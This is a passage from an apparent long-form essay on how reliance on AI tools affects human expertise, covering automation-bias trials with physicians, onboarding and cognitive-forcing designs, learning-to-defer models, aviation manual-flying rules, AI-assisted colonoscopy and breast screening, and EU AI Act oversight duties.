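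Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half got the model's own recommendations, which were free of errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

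Doctors offered sound advice from ChatGPT on all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice on three of them scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice for both, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

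The doctors in the trial lost 14 points despite 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have lost just as many points, or more.

A more encouraging trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same gap in its design. Among 58 doctors in Pakistan with AI training, those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The paper concludes that doctors need AI education, but both groups had received it, so the trial measured the benefit of the model, not the training. The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

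A general warning may do so little because a doctor who would score 43% alone has good reason to follow a model that scores about 83%. Telling her to be more critical helps only if she knows which advice to reject.

### Showing users where a tool fails

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people when to use a particular AI system and when to ignore it, through a short set of lessons they call onboarding.

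An algorithm prepares the lessons from examples with known answers and records of how people answered alone and when they chose to use the AI. It looks for groups of similar examples in which people ignore the AI when it is more accurate than they are, or follow it when it isn't. A language model describes each group in words, such as "clear highways at night", and revises the description when the algorithm finds examples that don't fit. In each lesson, the user answers one example with the AI's output in view, finds out who was right, and then reads the description of the group. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

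The researchers tested this on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Together, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Together, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Together, on-screen recommendations instead of lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

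On the photographs, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points. People who had taken them did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone, one of the few cases of complementarity in a decision task. They also worked faster, taking 5.9 seconds a photograph compared with 7.8. On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. On-screen recommendations about when to use the AI added about six seconds a question and seemed to make people do worse, though the drop could be due to chance.

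In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked into why onboarding had failed for the language model. They argue that a failure pattern is worth teaching only if it has high coverage and a high error ratio. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

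They applied these measures to school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one needs, with a minimum error ratio of 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three. GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, covering 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. A user who learnt that pattern would have no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Onboarding therefore faces the same difficulty as learning from experience, because a better tool leaves fewer obvious patterns to learn.

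Finding the patterns automatically was also a weak point. Stringham and colleagues compared machine-written descriptions with the known patterns. Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged at most 3.25 out of 5 for any model, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. A simpler method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came close to 4.

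The researchers also changed the test to measure whether people could predict when the AI would fail, rather than whether they answered more questions correctly. After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants predicted this better. But the participants were doctoral students and their friends. They also saw the same questions before and after the lessons, and there was no comparison group without lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

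The lessons also misled people. After them, the share of the AI's failures that participants correctly anticipated fell from 50% to 8% on machine-learning questions and from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Participants had apparently applied descriptions from the lessons to questions that didn't fit them. People need some knowledge of a subject to recognise what kind of question they face, so a list of the tool's weaknesses doesn't fully replace domain knowledge.

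Besides predicting whether the AI will fail, people need to judge whether they would do better on their own. People working alone got barely half the exam questions right, so someone could rightly distrust the AI on a question and still do best by taking its answer.

### Making people answer first

Lessons about one tool may go out of date at its next update, but a rule about when people see the tool's advice can stay useful through many updates. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such rules, which they call cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting an answer. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it.

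Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who were perhaps not the ones who most needed help. An employer who chose software by user satisfaction might well reject the designs that protect judgement best.

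Later evidence supports part of the idea. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own opinion, especially when they saw the AI's explanation first. But deferring more is harmful only if the advice is worse than the clinician's own answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who got the AI's assessment first scored at least as well as those who got it second.

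Answering first also commits people to an answer, which they may then defend. The quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' tournaments always answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, yet they usually kept a wrong answer when one of their two AIs gave the same answer. Strong teams were especially likely to do this. So the rule may protect a radiologist from the software's mistakes but make her slower to drop a wrong answer of her own.

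Across the wider research, attempts to improve reliance on AI have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven in which an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five in which it made reliance less appropriate, and six in which it had no clear effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are weak evidence of how experienced professionals would respond.

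### When do explanations help?

Explanations often don't help people reject bad advice, as the used-car experiment showed, even though bad advice should come with bad reasons. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and a meta-analysis in which explanations gave no benefit beyond that of seeing the AI's answer.

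One reason is that the explanation may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. Sánchez describes common methods that compute an approximate explanation after the prediction. Two of these methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Explanations are more useful when they contain something the reader can check. One quiz question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI teammate reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon. Anyone who knew that boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9 could redo the calculation, get 7, and see that the answer was nitrogen. The explanation was useful even though the answer was wrong, because it included the calculation that contained the error.

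Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But people were not good at judging which explanations to trust. They were swayed by quotations and surface similarity to the question, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. A citation helps the law student who opens the file and reads the cited line, but it may mislead someone who takes its presence as proof.

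### Does it help to show the tool's confidence?

A confidence score seems simpler to use than an explanation, but its usefulness depends on how well the model is calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. On the question about the elements, the AI that answered carbon gave 93% confidence, and the one that answered nitrogen gave 87%.

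Even good calibration isn't enough. If a tool is right in 75 of 100 cases and displays "75%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the score which 25 answers are wrong. The score has to vary with the case and, above all, be informative when the person and the AI disagree. In the quiz tournaments, the score was little better than a coin toss in those cases.

The user also has to compare the score with her own chance of being right. Mozannar and colleagues mention an experiment on guessing people's incomes in which showing both the person's and the AI's estimated confidence improved results.

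Confidence displays can work if the score has a better source than the model's own estimate. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that tested 72 AI-trained doctors on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a confidence rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

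The size of that benefit may depend on where the errors came from. The researchers planted them, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. If the rating models shared a real ChatGPT error, the light would be green despite the error. A fairer test would use errors the advising model made itself.

### Training the software to pass cases on

All these aids leave the radiologist to decide when to use the AI. Learning to defer gives that decision to the software, which answers some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) develops a version in which a classifier produces an answer and a rejector decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer.

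Training needs past cases with the right answer *y* and the person's answer *m*. Let *h* be the classifier's answer, and let *r* be 1 if the software passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. If ℓ is the loss from an answer and *c* the cost of the person's time, the software learns to minimise the average of

(1 − *r*) × ℓ(*h*, *y*) + *r* × (ℓ(*m*, *y*) + *c*)

The first part counts the software's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's errors on the cases passed to her. An older method, rejection learning, passes on the cases where the software's confidence is low, whether or not the person would do any better.

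Take 100 chest films of three kinds, and ignore the cost of the radiologist's time.

| Kind of film | Number | Software right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 95% | 90% |
| Old scars | 30 | 70% | 90% |
| Faint shadows | 20 | 60% | 50% |

On average, the software alone would get 80.5 right and the radiologist alone would get 82. If the software passed the faint shadows to her, where its confidence is lowest, the total would fall to 78.5, because she is even worse at reading them. If it passed her the scars instead, the total would be 86.5. In an experiment comparing the two methods, Madras and colleagues (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, found that learning to defer was more accurate whatever share of cases was passed on.

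Training the two parts together can improve results further. Once the radiologist reads all the scars, the classifier can use its limited capacity for other films. Suppose its accuracy falls to 50% on scars but rises to 70% on faint shadows. The classifier alone would now get only 76.5 films right, but together they would get 88.5.

There is a technical obstacle, because *r* can only be 0 or 1. A slight change to the software usually leaves every decision as it was, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss that treats "pass it on" as one more possible answer. If *q*(*y*) is the probability the software gives to the right answer and *q*(defer) the probability it gives to passing the case on, the loss is

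−log *q*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] log *q*(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong, so deferring lowers the loss only on cases like those she got right. Let *p* be her chance of being right on a certain kind of case, and *a* the chance that the most likely answer is right. The loss is lowest when that answer gets probability *a*/(1 + *p*) and deferring gets *p*/(1 + *p*). The software therefore defers exactly when *p* is greater than *a*, which is the delegation rule with time and checking left out. For the scars in the table, deferring gets 0.47 and the most likely answer gets 0.37.

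### What if the person changes?

The method learns *p* from old records and then treats it as fixed. Suppose a less experienced colleague replaces the radiologist and reads only 60% of the scars correctly. The jointly trained software still passes the scars to the colleague, and the total falls from 88.5 to 79.5, which is lower than the original software would have scored alone. The new software can't simply read the scars itself, because its training made it less accurate on them.

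The arrangement could wear down the radiologist's skill, since she now reads only the 30 films with scars. The loss function measures only whether today's answers are right, so it gives no credit for sending her a case that keeps her in practice. Nobody would notice the decline until the software failed or an update changed which films it passed on.

Researchers are working on more flexible versions. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for example, the software learns as cases arrive and the experts vary. But software can adjust to a fall in someone's accuracy only if it gets independent evidence of her mistakes. If the hospital treats her reports as the right answers, she will appear to be right every time.

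### Can experts' knowledge be written down?

Learning to defer uses an expert's past answers but not her reasons. The programmers who built the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s tried to record the reasons. They interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into rules of the form "if these signs are present, conclude this". MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, used hundreds of these rules to identify bacterial infections and suggest antibiotics. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, used thousands to check and complete customers' computer orders.

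Rules captured what specialists could put into words about their work. They captured much less of what specialists recognised at a glance, or of how they knew when an unusual case made a rule irrelevant. The Dreyfus brothers argued that rule-based systems could reach competence but not expertise, because experts don't normally work from rules.

Klein and his colleagues developed a better way to question experts, called the critical decision method. The interviewer asks an expert to recall one difficult incident rather than describe how she generally works. He then takes her through the incident several times, asking what she noticed at each point, what she expected to happen and what a beginner would have missed.

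Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers questioned nurses in this way about premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how. By going through particular incidents with them, the researchers put together a list of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

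Other nurses could learn from such a list, so experts can put more of their tacit knowledge into words than they first think. But, as with Polanyi's textbook symptoms, those nurses still have to learn to recognise the signs at the bedside, and the expert may be wrong about which signs she relied on.

Language models can now draft a record without interviewing anyone. Sánchez describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote illness scripts for 184 diseases. An illness script is a short summary of who gets a disease, what causes it and how it appears. Clinical experts judged 56% of the scripts good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. A newer model would probably do better. Still, experts had to sort the good scripts from the bad, which a student who had only the scripts could not have done.

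A record that was right when written can also go out of date. XCON's rules needed constant revision because the company kept changing its products. Those errors were fairly easy to see, since a wrongly configured computer would lack a part, but errors in medicine may be much harder to notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers finally checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. It was a statistical model rather than a record of experts' rules, and it may not have failed because of its age. But the doctors who used it did not recognise how badly it performed, because each of them saw one patient at a time.

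Someone therefore has to compare the record with what happens to patients and work out whether a mismatch comes from a bad rule, a new kind of patient or an unlucky month. People who still treat such patients and know what the record left out are best placed to do this. If a hospital wrote down its specialists' knowledge so that it could manage without them, it could still count its errors but would have trouble correcting the rules.

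## How can a team of people and machines be organised to keep it?

A hospital that still needs its specialists' judgement has to keep them in practice. Automation makes this difficult because it removes the routine work and leaves people to handle the rare failures. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, who mostly had to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong.

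Taking over from an automated system is harder than running the plant by hand every day. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, but someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct for it. They can't easily tell whether a problem comes from a fault or from what they have just done. They also start without a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

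Watching the controls doesn't keep the operator ready either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where little happens. Managers can make him keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does, he has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

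Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learnt by running them manually, and that later operators wouldn't have the same skills. Hospitals may now be relying in a similar way on radiologists who trained before AI software arrived.

One of her remedies was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Another was to shut the process down automatically when it fails, if stopping is simple and cheap. A breast-screening clinic could postpone a day's readings if its software crashed. But postponing wouldn't help with a cancer that the software missed while seeming to work normally, so the clinic would still need people who could find cancers themselves.

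### Scheduled work without the tool

Aviation comes closest to following Bainbridge's advice. American airlines must train their pilots in some kinds of manual flying. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the Federal Aviation Administration, lists exercises the agency had recently added to this training, such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Nearly all the pilots Casner and colleagues studied had mishandled an airspeed fault, including those who said they practised for puzzling readings.

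On ordinary flights, manual flying is voluntary. The FAA's non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. It encourages airlines to let them hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and perhaps sometimes an entire flight. It says the captain should decide when, after considering things like the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

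European guidance is more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, also encourages manual flying, but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots can practise it on commercial flights. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude.

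Neither document is evidence that such practice preserves skill. The test of Boeing 747 pilots suggests that the kind of practice matters, because they had mostly kept their hand-flying skills but not their navigation skills. A pilot who steers by hand but follows the flight director's instructions gets little practice at working out where the aircraft should go. The FAA therefore recommends practising with different combinations of equipment switched off, including the flight director.

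Permission to practise may not be enough to get people to practise. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) surveyed training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines, whose comments described pilots avoiding manual flying because they feared that flight-data monitoring would flag their deviations. Less experienced pilots also practised less than experienced ones, although they presumably needed the practice more.

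Some doctors want similar rules. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) reports a survey of 118 specialists who examine and treat lungs with instruments such as cameras. It found that 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, and 70% supported formal rules that would include a minimum number of unaided procedures. The survey measured opinions in a field that has hardly begun to use AI. Marchi and Corbetta cite an FAA requirement for minimum manual flying hours as a precedent, but FAA guidance warns airlines against such quotas.

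### What does unaided practice cost patients?

A pilot who flies by hand in good weather gives up little, but a doctor who switches off useful software may miss something. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much doctors might miss. It compared American Veterans Health Administration facilities that received polyp-detection software with others that did not. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026).

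| Facilities | Adenoma found, before | Adenoma found, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with the software | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| 97 without it | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

The software's availability therefore seems to have raised detection by about 4.9 percentage points. If doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without it, they would lose a tenth of that gain, or about 0.5 points, and find an adenoma in about five fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies.

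That could be a price worth paying if practice also keeps doctors sharper when the software is on. Let *f* be the share of procedures that doctors do unaided, *G* the gain from the software, and *D* the fall in their detection rate with the software that this practice prevents. Overall detection is higher with the practice sessions when

*f* × *G* < *D*

With *f* at 0.1 and *G* at 4.9 points, practice is worthwhile if it prevents a fall of more than about half a point. That is a small fall, but nobody has measured *D*, and the Polish clinics give reason to doubt that practice protects the skill. Doctors there did almost half of their colonoscopies without the software, and their unaided detection still fell. If the software caused that fall, switching it off for some patients isn't enough.

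The estimate of how much detection is lost without the software is also rough. Dominitz and colleagues measured the effect of having the software available, so if doctors often left it off, each unaided procedure would lose more than estimated. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a review of 48 trials, found that the same device raised detection by 15%. From a starting rate of 50%, that is 7.5 percentage points, and a tenth of that is about 0.75 points. The Veterans study did not follow patients to see whether finding more adenomas prevented cancers.

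How much patients lose when a doctor works without AI also depends on the doctor. Among doctors at the Veterans facilities who had found adenomas in fewer than 40% of colonoscopies, 55% reached that level after the software arrived, compared with 20% at facilities without it. Their patients have more to lose from an unaided session. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,356 people at centres where detection was already high. It found a significant gain from AI only in an exploratory subgroup, and the gain came mostly from tiny adenomas. Patients therefore lose least when unaided practice is done by the doctors who seem to need it least. Doctors with lower detection rates might do better to practise on recordings.

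Radiologists can practise unaided more easily because they can look at the same X-ray again. A radiologist can read a film unaided, write down her answer and then look at the software's marks, which takes extra time but doesn't lead to missed tumours. A colonoscopy team might be able to do something similar by having a nurse watch the software's screen and speak up if the doctor passes a marked polyp. The doctor would search unaided, and the patient would still have the software's protection. The doctor would also find out at once what she had missed, which she wouldn't learn from an ordinary unaided session.

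### Sorting cases by risk

Hospitals can also use AI to decide how much human attention each case gets. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, software gave each woman's images a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, whereas in the comparison group two radiologists read everything. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

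A later analysis checked whether the single readings had missed cancers. Sánchez reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and was just as good at clearing healthy women.

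This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any other arrangement in this section, but it concerns patients. The trial randomly assigned women, not radiologists, so it can't show how years of such work affect the radiologists. They had presumably learnt to read images under the old system, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants.

Rough arithmetic shows how radiologists' work changes. Screening 1,000 women used to take 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves about 1,120. Cancers are concentrated in the high-risk group, which still gets two readings, so the readings removed are mainly of normal images. About one reading in 200 used to contain a cancer that screening found. If two radiologists now read nearly all the cancers, about one in 90 does. Radiologists may therefore get as much practice with cancers as before, although they see them with the software's score attached.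 They get less practice at recognising the many forms a healthy breast can take.

The clinic also has to decide what to do with the time it saves. If it keeps all its radiologists and gives them other work in that time, each reads 44% fewer images. If it keeps each person's reading load the same, it needs 44% fewer readers and will probably train fewer too. Trainees could be affected most, because second readings are fairly safe work for someone who is still learning.

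A clinic could use a quarter of the saved readings to let trainees read lower-risk images independently alongside a radiologist. Reading work would then fall by 33% instead of 44%. The trainees would see normal images and find out whether an experienced colleague agreed with them. Whether this would produce good readers is unknown, but the clinic could at least calculate the extra reading work beforehand.

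### When there is too much to review

Sorting may be unavoidable when AI produces more than people can check. In a July 2026 study of 802 software developers, He and colleagues found that output per developer about doubled. If the same number of people review the code, each has about twice as much to read.

Suppose a team makes 50 changes to its software each week, and one in ten contains an error. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each change catches 80% of the errors, so she works 25 hours and misses one error a week. The team then starts making 100 changes a week with the same error rate. To review them all in the same 25 hours, she can spend only 15 minutes on each. If she catches half the errors at that pace, she misses five a week.

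| How the team handles 100 changes | Hours of review | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews all of them for 30 minutes | 50 | 2 |
| Reviews all of them for 15 minutes | 25 | 5 |
| Reviews a random half for 30 minutes | 25 | 6 |
| Reviews the riskiest half for 30 minutes | 25 | 2.8 |

The last row assumes that the half of the changes ranked riskiest contains nine of the ten errors. Sorting then does almost as well as doubling the hours of review. If the ranking is no better than chance, the result is the same as in the row above, and more than twice as many errors get through. The team can find out whether the ranking works only if someone also reviews a random sample of the changes ranked as safe.

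A manager who sees only that output has doubled might not notice the difference between two errors a week and six. The extra reviewing may also take up time senior developers used to spend writing code, so the people responsible for catching mistakes get less practice at writing it.

The team could instead slow the AI down. Bainbridge argued that if an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A software team might limit how many AI-written changes can wait for review at once. It would lose only the extra output that nobody had time to check properly.

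### Planting test cases

Airports keep baggage screeners alert for threats they almost never see by testing them as they work. Security software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message tells her that it was a test, and if she lets it through, she learns that she missed one. Most screeners will never see a real bomb at work, so without planted images they would get no practice at finding one and their managers couldn't measure how well they do it.

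A hospital could do the same with AI errors. It would mix old films into a radiologist's list, including some that the software had read wrongly, and tell her straight after each one whether she had caught the mistake. In the earlier example of a tool used 2,500 times a year and wrong 0.2% of the time, the user noticed one example of each kind of failure every four years. If the hospital planted one error a week for 50 weeks, spread evenly over the ten kinds, she would learn of five examples of each kind every year.

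Bainbridge warned against a version of this idea, in which the computer is made to fail more often just to keep operators attentive, because she thought they would stop trusting it. In this example the radiologist would encounter 55 errors a year instead of five, so the software would seem about eleven times as unreliable as it is. She might start to reject good advice, or check everything so thoroughly that the software saved her no time. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

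Airports avoid most of this problem because the planted gun tests the screener, not a machine's advice. A hospital could reduce it by labelling each planted film as soon as the person reading it has decided, and by regularly telling readers the software's true error rate. It's unclear whether people can keep that rate separate in their minds from the one they see with planted films included. The hospital can fairly easily test whether they become too suspicious by comparing how often they reject correct advice before and after the planting starts.

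Planted cases have two other limits. The hospital can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so a radiologist could catch every planted error and still miss a new kind. The hospital also has to keep planted films out of real patients' records.

### Protecting junior roles

Planted cases help people who can already read a film. Beginners need something closer to an apprenticeship, but firms have little reason to offer one if routine work no longer covers its cost. Rousse and Scapini propose that organisations create protected novice roles, where juniors get limited assignments with real consequences and regular human review.

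Within these roles, Rousse and Scapini want what they call AI-calibrated apprenticeship. The novice still meets the typical situations of the work, but partly through AI. She compares its output with examples whose answers she knows, practises working out why it failed, and hears from an experienced colleague why a particular answer is or isn't good enough. A novice accountant, for example, wouldn't have to do every reconciliation by hand, but would do enough to sense when the AI's version looks wrong. Rousse and Scapini don't say how many reconciliations would be enough, and they describe their answer as exploratory.

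They also suggest shared libraries of AI failures, which would give juniors more mistakes to study than they could encounter alone. Each entry would need to record the tool's version, the input, the output and how someone knew the output was wrong. Someone would have to remove entries when an update fixed the fault. The library would also contain only errors that people had noticed, and errors that look right are the hardest to notice.

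Molly Kinder, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has proposed copying medicine more directly by turning entry-level jobs into residencies, like those in which new doctors treat patients under supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *The Office Apprenticeship That Built Generations of Experts Is Disappearing*. Juniors would have a recognised claim on their seniors' time, but someone would have to pay for that time. American taxpayers fund much of the cost of medical residencies, and a law firm that set up a residency alone would risk losing its trainees to rivals as soon as they finished.

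Some employers are trying cheaper ways to train this judgement. One property firm has juniors assess a local market themselves, walking the streets and studying the traffic, before they compare their work with an AI-generated assessment. This shares most of the features common to the successful learning trials, because the juniors produce their own work first and then see how the AI's differs. But they learn which assessment was right only if a senior colleague can settle the disagreements or they can check them against later prices.

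Bank of America has kept its intern numbers close to 4,000 in 2026 and is building AI simulations to compress years of experience into less time. Simulations can show a trainee many rare cases quickly. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted simulator training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than responses to particular faults.

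In medicine, protecting trainees' skills may mean keeping the tool from them for a while. Calafiore describes an editorial, published with the Veterans study, which raises the concern that polyp software could leave trainees with poor skills and hide the problem until someone removes it. The editorial also questions whether trainees should have the software at all. But the software helps trainees find more adenomas, as *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* concludes from randomised trials. Having a supervisor watch the software's screen while the trainee searches without it might resolve some of this conflict between training and detection, but it would take up the supervisor's time.

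None of these employers or researchers has yet reported whether juniors trained in these ways catch more AI errors than other juniors. An employer with several offices could find out fairly cheaply by starting the scheme in a randomly chosen half of them and giving all its juniors the same test a year later.

### Measuring people without the tool

An employer can't tell whether any of these arrangements works unless it regularly measures how well its people do without AI. Many employers lack this information. In the airline survey that Halldale reports, 30% of respondents admitted having limited knowledge of their pilots' manual flying skills. Among the lung specialists, 78% thought it important to monitor performance over time after AI is introduced.

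Ordinary records are a poor way to detect a decline in one person's unaided skill. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in adenoma detection as large as the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 820 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. A doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year, one in ten of them unaided, would take about 27 years to do 820 unaided. Twenty such doctors would together take less than a year and a half, but their pooled records would show only whether the group was getting worse, not which doctors needed help.

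A test with known answers is faster. The hospital could show a doctor recordings in which experts have located every polyp. If her detection rate fell from 70% to 60%, tests with about 350 polyps each would usually reveal the drop, and she could finish each test in a few sittings if the clips were short. The test wouldn't measure how well she handles the camera, and it would need new recordings each time because she might remember the answers.

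Familiar tests can overstate people's skill. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the required manual exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual automatic guidance. A hospital might likewise test doctors on unusual healthy lungs and rare tumours as well as textbook cases. It should also test them while they use the software, including on cases the software gets wrong, because a doctor can keep her unaided skill and still stop noticing the software's errors.

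How the employer uses the scores affects whether people practise at all. EASA sensibly wants airlines to use flight data to watch how manual flying affects precision, but the pilots in Halldale's report avoided manual flying because they didn't want to show up in that data. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey, complained that safety departments often held information that training departments needed. An employer could let trainers see individual scores and give managers only group results, unless someone scores so low that they could endanger patients or passengers. People would then have less reason to hide the weaknesses that practice is meant to correct.

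### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

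Those duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

The oversight rules don't explicitly require anyone to maintain a skill. The Act doesn't set an amount of unaided practice or require a test of unaided performance. An employer could appoint a competent overseer and let her skill fade over five years without being specifically required to check it. One could argue that the rules indirectly require skills to be maintained, since a recruiter who can no longer assess an application without the software may lack the competence to oversee it.

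The Act also has a provision on AI literacy, which first applied in February 2025. As adopted in 2024, it required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. The European Commission later proposed softening this duty. Even the original duty did not require staff to be able to work without AI. A hospital could have tried to meet it with a course like the 20-hour one in Pakistan, whose graduates were still misled by ChatGPT's errors.

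Professional guidance can take the same approach. Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) name deskilling as a risk in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography on AI in heart ultrasound. The remedy they list is education in data literacy, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. This should help staff question the software, but it doesn't give them practice at measuring a heart themselves.

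## Is human judgement still worth keeping once AI outperforms experts?

Having experts practise without AI, protecting junior jobs and testing people regularly all cost money, and some of the practice means a slightly worse examination for patients. An employer may accept this while its experts still improve on the AI's work. Once the AI is clearly better than they are, the employer could reasonably ask what benefit it gets for the money.

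### The case for letting it go

People have given up plenty of skills without missing them. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and many drivers can't cross a city without satellite navigation. They have lost a real ability, but they still get the right answer or reach the right street, and they save time. Oettl and colleagues compare AI to the calculator and say that medicine shouldn't aim to preserve its current practices against technological change. Their article is a narrative review, the weakest grade of medical evidence, so the comparison is plausible for doctors but not established.

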